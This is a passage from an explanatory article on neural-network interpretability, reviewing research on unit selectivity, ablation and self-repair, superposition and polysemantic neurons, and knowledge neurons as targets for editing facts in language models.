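Still, selectivity is only a rough guide to which class will suffer. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a correlation of only about 0.22 in magnitude between a unit's selectivity and the largest loss for any class. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict which class would suffer most from removing each unit, based on the unit's selectivity for every class. When tested on new copies of the network, it was right 38 per cent of the time. That is far better than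 guessing among 365 classes, but anyone using it to plan an edit would be wrong more often than right.

But the averaging argument doesn't explain all of the original result. In a network with 1,000 classes, removing a unit that only one class depends on can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is easy to miss. With ten classes, the drop could be as large as 10 points, and two of the three original networks had ten classes.

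### Redundancy and cumulative ablation

Another possible explanation is redundancy. Suppose a network answers "cat" when the evidence for a cat exceeds 2, and two identical units each add 3 to that evidence whenever a cat is present. Removing either unit leaves 3, so the answer doesn't change, but removing both leaves 0, and the network no longer recognises cats. Testing the units one at a time would therefore give the false impression that neither matters.

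Cumulative ablation removes units in sequence, for example from most to least selective, and compares the decline in accuracy with the decline from removing units in random order. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) did this with simple networks without convolutions in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*. They ranked units by how much each one's activity revealed about a picture's class, and by a measure of selectivity similar to the original index.

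Two layers of one of their networks, which sorted photographs into ten classes, responded very differently when units were removed. In the third hidden layer, about 70 units carried all the useful information. Removing them destroyed the network's ability to classify, while removing all the others made almost no difference. In the fourth hidden layer, the best 100 units were enough for full accuracy, but the researchers had to remove about 250 units before the network stopped working.

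Amjad and colleagues also found that comparing units across layers can reverse the result. Units in deeper layers tend to be more selective, and removing them tends to do less damage because those layers contain more redundancy. If a researcher pools all the layers, selective units therefore look unimportant. Within a single layer, the more selective and informative units generally mattered more. (Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.)

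This doesn't fully settle the dispute. Morcos and colleagues had also checked each layer separately and still found no relationship between selectivity and importance in the later layers. They removed single units, and their convolutional networks used batch normalisation, a common training technique that keeps activations in a stable range. Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in networks trained with batch normalisation. Whether selectivity predicts importance seems to depend on how the network was trained as well as on how many units the experimenter removes.

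A unit can also be essential without being selective. Amjad and colleagues describe two on-off units and a network that outputs "class A" when exactly one of them is on. If each unit is on half the time for both classes, its state alone doesn't help predict the class, and its selectivity is 0. Yet removing either unit reduces the network's accuracy to chance.

Zhou and colleagues also removed units cumulatively, at each step choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing randomly chosen units had a negligible effect. So although no class depended entirely on one unit, much of its accuracy depended on a fairly small group. An editor could target that group, but many of its units probably also serve other classes, which would make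 the edit less local.

### Does a network need selective units at all?

Removing a unit from a finished network shows how well that network copes without a part it had throughout training. It can't show whether training could have produced an equally good network without selective units. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos tested this by changing what the network learned to minimise:

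loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity during training, and a positive α rewards it. The researchers exempted the output layer, which has one unit per class by design.

On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, a moderate penalty on selectivity lowered one network's average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised its accuracy from 51.57 to 53.60 per cent. A stronger penalty reduced selectivity to 0.12 and left the network about as accurate as one trained normally. Accuracy fell below that level only when selectivity was about 0.10 or lower. In a second network, trained on ten classes, the researchers cut selectivity about twentyfold, and accuracy fell by about 2 per cent. Rewarding selectivity did more harm. Even the smallest reward lowered accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, and a large one reduced it to about 25 per cent.

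The penalty could shift selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective weighted combination of units in each layer. The selectivity of these combinations also fell as the penalty increased, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. In those layers, a selective combination could still exist after the single units had become less selective.

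*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) suggests that, given these results, the selectivity of single units may be a "red herring" for understanding how networks work. That goes too far for editing, because someone editing a model has to work with the network that training produced, and that network may rely heavily on its selective units even if a different one could have done without them.

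### How many "object detectors" are there?

The dispute also depends on what counts as selective. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied several measures to the same units of AlexNet, this time trained on ImageNet. The team included Jeffrey Bowers, the defender of grandmother cells. In the last hidden layer they examined 2,239 units:

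- By the original selectivity index, 1,487 units scored above 0.9.
- By precision, the share of a unit's 60 most activating pictures that belong to one class, 14 units scored above 0.9.
- By the localist standard, under which every picture of one class must activate the unit more than any other picture does, there were none.

A unit in an earlier layer shows why the measures disagree. Of the 60 pictures that activated it most, 59 showed Monarch butterflies, so its precision was 0.98. Its selectivity index was 0.92. Those 59 were only about 5 per cent of the 1,241 Monarch pictures the network classified correctly, and another 72 of them didn't activate the unit at all, even though it looks like a butterfly detector by either measure.

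Lowering the threshold catches more Monarchs but also lets through many other pictures. At the threshold that best separated Monarchs from the rest, about 99 per cent of the pictures that passed were not Monarchs. This is partly because Monarchs are rare among the more than 700,000 pictures. Even if a unit responded to 95 per cent of Monarchs and only 5 per cent of other pictures, about 97 per cent of the pictures that passed would be false alarms. The number of false alarms still matters for editing, because changing the unit's output would affect all of those pictures.

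The selectivity index does not reflect this because it compares averages. The butterfly unit stayed at zero for more than 80 per cent of all the pictures, so its average for other classes was low even though some 120,000 pictures of other things activated it. If most units the index ranks as selective are like this, it is less surprising that their selectivity predicts so little about the effect of removing them. Gale and colleagues suggest that the butterfly unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other classes. That would also explain why removing selective units tends to impair the model's recognition of particular classes without eliminating it.

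### Self-repair in language models

In language models, later parts of the network often make up for a missing component, which makes ablation even harder to interpret. Besides its MLP block, each transformer layer has an attention block, made up of several "heads" that work in parallel to move information from one token's vector to another's.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) as it completed 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention block at a time with its output on other prompts. They then compared two quantities. The direct effect is what a block itself adds to the score of the predicted token, with everything after it held fixed. The total effect is how much the score changes when the rest of the model can respond. (These scores, called logits, are the numbers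 that the model converts into probabilities.)

The total effect of removing a block was often smaller than its direct effect, even though removal could also disrupt later blocks. In some cases a later attention block contributed more than before. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables units during training, so this compensation was not learned from training with missing units.

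McGrath and colleagues argue, with regard to the earlier dispute, that measuring only the total effect of an ablation is not enough, because removing the more important components may disrupt the network least.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same self-repair when single attention heads were removed from several families of models running on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is self-repair. The amount varied greatly from one token to the next, and removing a head sometimes raised the score.

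Part of the repair happens because the model divides the final vector by a measure of its size before computing the scores. Removing a head usually makes the vector smaller, so the remaining contributions are larger after the division. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. Another part comes from neurons that partly cancel what an earlier component wrote. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the score falls by only 0.3.

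Recent work suggests that this kind of cancellation is common even when nothing has been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) report that in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that "self-repair" is largely the release of opposition that was already present before the ablation.

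Ahmad and colleagues asked four models, including Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, whether statements were true. The statements came in pairs, one true and one false, that differed in one detail. In each model, the researchers gave one or two neurons the activations they had on the other statement in the pair. This shrank the gap between the scores for the right and wrong verdicts by 53 to 57 per cent.

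The researchers then varied the strength of this change and measured the responses of 81 later neurons and directions. Most responded roughly in proportion throughout the normal range, whereas a part that switched on only after damage would have stayed flat and then risen. Of the 81, 52 worked against the main neurons' signal and 16 reinforced it. The researchers had first noticed the main neurons because their activations separated true statements from false ones most sharply, so here selectivity was a good guide to importance. But these neurons affect verdicts on many statements, so editing them is a poor way to change one fact.

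Self-repair may also weaken as models grow. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to ...", where the model should answer "Mary". They removed enough of the heads that retrieve the name to take away 0.5 of the lead "Mary" had over "John". A model with 410 million parameters recovered slightly more than it lost, while one with 12 billion still lost about 0.38.

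The main reason is that some heads in the small model strongly lower the score of the leading name, so ablation can remove more of this opposition. These heads normally reduce Mary's lead by about 1.1, compared with 0.2 in the large model. Gupta and colleagues found a similar trend in a second family of models, but they tested only this one task. If the trend holds more widely, ablation should measure a component's importance more accurately in larger models, and a unit that seems safe to remove from a small model may not be safe to remove from a large one.

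### What a small effect means for an edit

Suppose a model says that Mara Lindqvist works at Northgate Bank, and switching off one neuron barely changes that answer. The neuron may be idle, it may have copies, or later neurons may cancel most of what it adds. If it has copies, editing one to promote Calder Rail would leave the others promoting Northgate Bank. If a later neuron subtracts 0.7 for every 1 that the first neuron adds to the leading answer, an edit that makes the first neuron add 2 to Calder Rail's score may raise that score by only 0.6 overall.

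Making the change stronger would also increase its effect on every other input that activates the neuron. The result would be hard to predict, because Ahmad and colleagues found that the opposing responses level off once the change goes far beyond the normal range.

Even a neuron that responds only to Mara could be one of many copies, and the model might answer just as well without it. To find out, a researcher can remove the suspected copies together, or remove one component while holding later ones at their normal values. Gupta and colleagues used the second method in their 12-billion-parameter model, removing heads that directly contributed about 0.85 to the right name's lead. The lead fell by 0.58 when the rest of the model could respond, and by 1.02 when they held the main compensating heads fixed.

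## Does one neuron carry one meaning or several?

Editing or removing a neuron that serves two purposes is risky because it affects both. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things, and monosemantic if it responds to only one. The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014. It responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* reports that it also responds to cats' legs, and gives the usual interpretation, which is that cats and cars share no underlying feature and the neuron happened to acquire both.

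Language models seem to have such neurons too. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) shows one neuron that responds only to French text and another that responds to six unrelated token sequences. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". Much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as the sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope these features will separate the meanings that neurons seem to mix.

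### Five features in two dimensions

Why would training produce a neuron for cats and cars? Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another. But if a network tolerates slight overlaps, the number of available directions grows exponentially with *n*. (In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.016.)

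Overlapping features interfere with each other, so activating one slightly changes the readings of the others. This interference is tolerable if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because they are then rarely active together. A nonlinearity such as ReLU can filter out the small errors.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover all five. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important, one on each dimension. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

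The pentagon is simple enough to work through by hand. Give each feature *i* an arrow **v**ᵢ of length 1, with 72 degrees between neighbouring arrows. To store features with strengths *x*₁ to *x*₅, the network adds up the arrows:

**h** = *x*₁**v**₁ + *x*₂**v**₂ + *x*₃**v**₃ + *x*₄**v**₄ + *x*₅**v**₅

To read feature *j*, it multiplies **h** by that feature's arrow, adds a constant and applies ReLU:

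reading = ReLU(**v**ⱼ · **h** + *b*)

The dot product of two arrows of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for arrows two corners apart. So adding 1 along feature 1 raises the readings of features 2 and 5 by 0.31 and lowers those of features 3 and 4 by 0.81. ReLU alone removes the negative errors, and setting *b* to −0.31 also removes the positive ones.

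| Active features | Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | Before *b* and ReLU | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 only | After | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | Before *b* and ReLU | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 2 | After | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | Before *b* and ReLU | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | After | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

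When one feature is active, the network identifies it correctly, although the reading is 0.69 instead of 1, which longer arrows would correct. It also identifies two neighbouring features when they are active together. But when features 1 and 3 are active together, the network misses both and outputs feature 2, which is inactive. No filter could fix this, because features 1 and 3 together produce exactly the same **h** as feature 2 alone at a strength of 0.62.

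How much this matters depends on sparsity. If each feature is active on 10 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, about 3.6 per cent of inputs will activate two features that are far apart on the pentagon and no others. If each is active on 1 per cent, the share falls to about 0.05 per cent.

Now suppose an experimenter silences the horizontal number by setting it to zero. If arrow 1 lies along the horizontal axis, this erases feature 1. Arrows 2 and 3 both end up pointing straight up, with lengths of 0.95 and 0.59, so the network's outputs no longer distinguish them correctly. When only feature 3 is present, the network outputs 0.25 for feature 2 and only 0.04 for feature 3. The same problem affects features 4 and 5, whose arrows both end up pointing down, so silencing one of the two numbers damages all five features.

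The two axes in this example are not quite neurons. The toy network never acts on the two stored numbers separately, so rotating the whole pentagon would not change any reading. Elhage and colleagues normally reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates that a function such as ReLU treats one at a time, which makes features more likely to line up with them. The neurons in an MLP block fit this definition but the dimensions of the residual stream do not, so the pentagon is a better picture of the residual stream. The researchers thought it "very unclear" how far their results would extend to real networks.

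A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. If two features are at right angles in a two-dimensional space, and each lies at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features. Yet there are no more features than dimensions, and the features don't interfere. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes this case and two others, one in which features are not directions and one in which representations have no separate features. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars is therefore weak evidence for superposition until someone rules out these alternatives.

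### The superposition catastrophe

Psychologists used the word "superposition" for a related problem long before this. In 2014 Bowers and several colleagues wrote about the "superposition catastrophe", which occurs when a network has to hold several things in mind at once using the same units. Suppose four units represent four words with these patterns:

- CAT: 1100
- DOG: 0011
- SUN: 1010
- MAP: 0101

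All four units turn on when the network holds CAT and DOG together, and also when it holds SUN and MAP, so the blended pattern doesn't show which pair it is holding. Giving each word its own unit would remove this ambiguity.

Bowers and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which carries its activity forward from one step to the next, to hold several words at once. The network learned units selective for single letters and single words, and learned more of them when it had to hold more words. They suggested that the brain has selective cells for the same reason.

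The failure with features 1 and 3 of the pentagon is a small superposition catastrophe, but the two accounts differ on how training deals with it. Elhage and colleagues expect a network to tolerate occasional ambiguity so that it can fit in more features, which makes its units mixed. Bowers and colleagues expect a network to avoid the ambiguity by learning selective units. Both could be right about different networks, because Elhage and colleagues assume that things rarely occur together, whereas Bowers and colleagues force them to. Most text mentions many things at once, and neither experiment settles whether the pressure towards mixed units or selective ones is stronger in a language model.

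### Were the classic examples misread?

In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers mistook ordinary generalization for arbitrary mixing. He calls this a working hypothesis. Cammarata was one of the researchers who made polysemanticity famous. He earlier studied InceptionV1 at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, a startup that studies the insides of AI models.

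*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises the researcher's new reading of the cat-and-car neuron, which is that it responds to a V shape found in both cats and cars. If so, the neuron has one meaning, and researchers missed it because they were looking for the name of an object. The neuron would still be no safer to edit, because changing its output would affect how the model processes both cats and cars.

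Another classic example is a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car detector appeared to feed into several dog neurons in the next layer. They took this for superposition, with the network storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron recovers "car" from that combination. He also knows of no other published circuit with this structure.

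He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. In his main experiment, he retrained the network with ordinary architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn, without changing its size or training data. He judges 99 to 100 per cent of the last-layer neurons in the retrained versions to be easily interpretable. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixtures, the mixtures should have remained, because the number of neurons was the same.

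Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Under superposition, a smaller network should combine more unrelated things in each neuron. He reports that neurons in small networks instead covered coarser categories. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks had several neurons for particular kinds. This is strong evidence about InceptionV1, where researchers first described the problem. But it depends on people judging whether a neuron's inputs belong together, and a person looking for a common theme can often find one.

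He attributes the remaining polysemanticity mostly to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new uses from old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last uses would call them unrelated.

For language models, Cammarata relies on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, but the models, tools and standards have all changed since then.

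A "pole" is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Gated neurons can be strongly active in either direction, so a neuron with one role per pole may have two roles. An edit that replaces the neuron's written vector *w* with *w* + *d* can therefore have an unintended effect at one pole, even when each pole has only one role. For example, if *d* promotes Calder Rail, and the neuron's activation is 5 on questions about Mara Lindqvist's employer and −4 on some other topic, the edit adds 5*d* in the first case, as intended, but subtracts 4*d* in the second and pushes the model away from Calder Rail.

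Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages also depend on how weak an activation one includes. He describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that activates weakly on other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Its seemingly unrelated activations often came just before the word "boat", which the analysis had missed because it looked only at the preceding text. These findings make the neuron easier to understand, but they also show that editing it would affect a wider range of text.

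### Testing neurons in language models

Arora, Wu and colleagues reconsidered neurons earlier in 2026, before Cammarata did. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as SAE features. If a researcher can trace a model's behaviour through as few neurons as SAE features, there is less reason to train an SAE.

The fullest measurements come from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), by Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

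To test how many of a neuron's activations matter, they first set the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the chosen experts to zero on each pass through the model. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9 per cent. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

This measures sparseness (how few units are active at once), not selectivity. Keeping 7.8 per cent of activations means keeping the average neuron's activation on about one in 13 of the tokens that reach its expert. A neuron that responded only to the *Titanic* would have its activation kept far less often. The average probably combines many neurons that respond to few things with some that respond to a great many, as it may in the human hippocampus.

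Tigges and colleagues looked at how the rest of the model uses each neuron. For different inputs, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output, then grouped similar patterns into "modes". Two inputs that look unrelated belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same part in both. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that was far more important than the others. One neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. They describe some neurons as "genuinely polysemantic", meaning that these neurons carry more than one meaning.

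The last step was to check whether short descriptions of the neurons were any good. AI agents experimented on a neuron and wrote a description, and another model had to work from the description alone:

- It predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, in a comparison with random text.
- It estimated the neuron's activation token by token where activation was high. These estimates recovered 73 per cent of the damage from ablation that it was possible to recover.
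- It wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The token-by-token result is the most relevant to editing, because it comes from testing a description against the neuron's effect on the model. The 95 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks, for the same reason that the Monarch unit in AlexNet was a poor butterfly detector. Suppose a neuron fires in one of every 1,000 passages, and the description is wrong about 5 per cent of the passages where it fires and 5 per cent of those where it doesn't. The description will then produce more than 50 false alarms for every correct detection.

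### Different inputs, the same output

Two weeks later, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), which looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in a prompt about a password-cracking tool and in a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. A researcher who saw only the inputs would call it polysemantic, because the topics have nothing obvious in common. But in both prompts the neuron adds *John*, once for John the Ripper and once for John the Evangelist. The neuron's automatic description, which is based on its activating inputs, doesn't mention John.

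This can happen because many different inputs can make a neuron's activation large, but the vector *w* that it writes is the same every time. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector": the context determines how much of the vector the neuron adds, but the direction is fixed apart from its sign. (In the *John* neuron only the negative activations matter, so it adds −*w*.)

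A fixed vector could still contain two unrelated meanings. If *w* were the sum of a direction for *John* and a direction for *volcano*, the neuron would promote both whenever it fired. Shone and Dunlap used a tool they call the J-lens to interpret output vectors, and tested these interpretations by switching neurons off. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

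The finding only concerns concepts that a neuron adds "at once". A neuron that adds one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative would pass this test, because it never adds both together. The finding also doesn't rule out a neuron that adds *John* in hundreds of unrelated contexts. Editing the *John* neuron to change the name of the Gospel's author would also change what it adds in the prompt about passwords. A consistent output makes the effect of an edit easier to predict, but it does not confine the edit to one fact.

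Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Some earlier work had suggested that each layer represents concepts in its own way, so a vector that means *John* in one layer might mean something else in the next. A shared meaning makes sense because every layer adds to the same residual stream. Researchers can therefore compare the outputs of neurons in different layers, which is useful when several neurons promote the answer that an editor wants to change.

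### Neurons that respond to a word

The *John* neuron writes the same word in unrelated contexts. A neuron can also respond to the same word in unrelated senses, such as a bank that lends money and the bank of a river. Standard measures count these as two concepts, which is taken as a sign of superposition. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) tested the simpler explanation that the neuron responds to the word *bank*.

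One study compared pairs of sentences covering all four combinations of same or different word and same or different meaning. For each pair, it measured how similar the MLP activations were at the target word. It tested nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, on 407 words with several senses.

In every model, two senses of one word produced more similar activations than two words with one sense. In LLaMA-2-70B, for example, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning. To compare layers, they calculated

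*R* = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both the same − both different)

*R* is 0 when word and meaning contribute equally to the overlap and 1 when the word accounts for all of it. In GPT-2, a small early language model, *R* fell from 0.74 in the early layers to 0.29 in the late layers, as the model resolved which sense of the word fit the context.

When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score to account for neurons that detect word forms, between 6.5 and 10.4 per cent of the flagged neurons in GPT-2 no longer counted as polysemantic, a figure they call a conservative lower bound. This supports the view that the inputs a neuron responds to are less arbitrary than they look, but it explains only part of polysemanticity. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not solve the problem, since between 18 and 36 per cent of the features active for ambiguous words blended two senses.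 One feature fired for 232 ambiguous words, although its automatic label was about adjectives and adverbs of sound or scale.

Neurons that distinguish the senses may be better targets for editing, but fewer than 1 per cent of neurons did so strongly. In GPT-2, removing neurons selective for one of the two senses raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text, by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by 0.10 on sentences with the other. The result was less clear for the other sense, where removing the selective neurons raised perplexity by 0.55 but removing random neurons lowered it by slightly more.

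Ait Hou and Hwa also tried this with ROME, a method for editing facts in an MLP block. This is about as direct a test of choosing selective neurons as anyone has run. Restricting the edit to sense-selective neurons raised its selectivity score from 0.519 to 0.540, while restricting it to neurons that ignore the sense gave a score of 0.512. The improvement is statistically reliable, but the edit became only a little more local, far less than the contrast between "clean" and "polysemantic" neurons would suggest.

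### Objections to the revision

The most detailed reply to Goodfire so far concerns the 92.2 per cent figure, which comes from a single model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep per token for their loss to rise by no more than the same 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rises with size in the study's other three families of ordinary, single-MLP models.

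Goodfire's count also left out the shared expert, a block that processes every token without routing. With it included, inneratom-ai found that the same model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12 per cent if all neurons compete in one ranking. Both results are still sparse, though less so than 7.8 per cent.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends mostly legal text to one expert, a neuron there that responds to any formal language will seem to specialise in law. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They have not yet repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where they expect the router to depend much less on the token itself.

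This means that one neuron is usually a very small part of what the model does with a token, so having one clear meaning doesn't give a neuron much control over the prediction. It doesn't show that individual neurons have several meanings, because a prediction could depend on 286,000 neurons that each have exactly one. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes one exception, a prediction that survived largely intact when researchers kept only ten MLP neurons across six layers and removed the rest of the MLP computation in those layers. They found no similarly small set of neurons for many other prompts, perhaps because the model uses too many neurons at once to handle them.

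Other results still support the older account. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, directions that combine many neurons were easier to interpret and more complete than individual neurons. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata could reasonably blame its architecture. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) is harder to dismiss. It describes a language model in which only the few most active neurons in each MLP block can fire, and its neurons were highly monosemantic. Because the researchers knew what these neurons did, they could compress the model and trace how polysemantic neurons appeared. So a shortage of room can produce polysemanticity in a language model, even if it was not the cause in InceptionV1.

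A neuron that has one role in ordinary web text may have another on inputs missing from the test data. This matters because, as testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, one reason to study the insides of models is to anticipate what they will do in unfamiliar situations. Similarly, an edit that works on the wordings tested may fail on others.

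A fixed vector may also not always have a fixed meaning. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that produced four different behaviours when added to a model's activations at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each produced one behaviour, and whose sum produced an unrelated third. A neuron adds the same *w* at many strengths and always alongside other neurons, so its effect could change in these ways too. However, Hewitt optimised the vectors to behave like this, so the results show that such changes are possible but not that they are usual for the directions a model's own neurons write.

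Haider et al. (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, report something similar in neurons that nobody had designed to behave this way. They linked concepts to ranges of a neuron's activation, so that a moderate value might indicate one concept and a high value another. Intervening only within the target concept's range did substantially less damage to other concepts than masking the whole neuron. If this is common, looking only at a neuron's strongest activations will make it seem more selective than it is.

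Even if every neuron carried exactly one meaning, there would still be superposition, because all the neurons write to the same residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 MLP neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in total, but its residual stream has only 4,096 dimensions. With about 112 neurons per dimension, the vectors they write cannot all be at right angles to one another. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) accepts something like superposition in the residual stream for a similar reason, but not in the MLP neurons, arguing that superposition everywhere would create too much noise and that compression is much more necessary in the residual stream.

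Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even if we had a perfect list of a model's features, those features would still read and write through too few dimensions. Unrelated components can therefore have strong connections in the weights, some of them useless or harmful to the model. This holds whether neurons carry one meaning or several, though the paper predates Cammarata's essay and still treats them as polysemantic. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between features went unused across millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. If an edit makes a neuron write something new, a previously harmless connection may start to affect the model's behaviour.

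## Can a single neuron hold a fact or a person?

The ideal target for changing one fact would be a neuron, or a small group of neurons, that the model uses only for that fact. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) reported groups close to this in BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words, and called them knowledge neurons. More recently, researchers have looked for single neurons that stand for a whole person or place.

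### Finding knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues started from prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and measured how much each MLP neuron contributed to the right answer. Let *P*(*a*) be the probability of "Dublin" when one neuron has activation *a*, and let *ā* be that neuron's normal activation on the prompt. The neuron's attribution score adds up the effect of raising its activation gradually from zero to *ā*:

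score = *ā* × ∫₀¹ *P*′(α*ā*) dα = *P*(*ā*) − *P*(0)

Here *P*′ is the rate at which the probability changes with the activation. The researchers approximated the integral in 20 steps. The right-hand side, which follows from ordinary calculus, is the amount by which the probability would fall if someone switched off that neuron alone, so the score is equivalent to an ablation result. If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.60 normally and 0.45 without the neuron, the score is 0.15.

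A neuron could score highly because of a prompt's wording rather than the fact. The researchers therefore scored neurons on an average of about nine wordings of each fact and kept those that scored at least a fifth of the maximum on most of them. They did this for 27,738 facts covering 34 relations, such as capital city or place of birth. This left an average of about four of BERT's 36,864 MLP neurons per fact.

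That figure is weak evidence about how BERT stores facts, because the researchers adjusted the last cut-off until the average was between two and five. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared 0.09. The neurons' responses to text from the web also made sense. Those for Ireland's capital were strongly active on a sentence calling Dublin the capital and much less active on one praising it as a place to visit.

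For comparison, Dai and colleagues also picked neurons by how active they were, which is roughly what someone does when they look for a way to edit a model by watching which units respond. This worked badly. Even facts with different relations shared about two of their four neurons, and setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by only 1.5 per cent. Zeroing the neurons chosen by attribution lowered it by 29 per cent, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent.

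These are relative changes, so an answer's probability would fall from 0.50 to about 0.35. Some fall was to be expected, since the researchers had chosen neurons whose removal lowers the probability.

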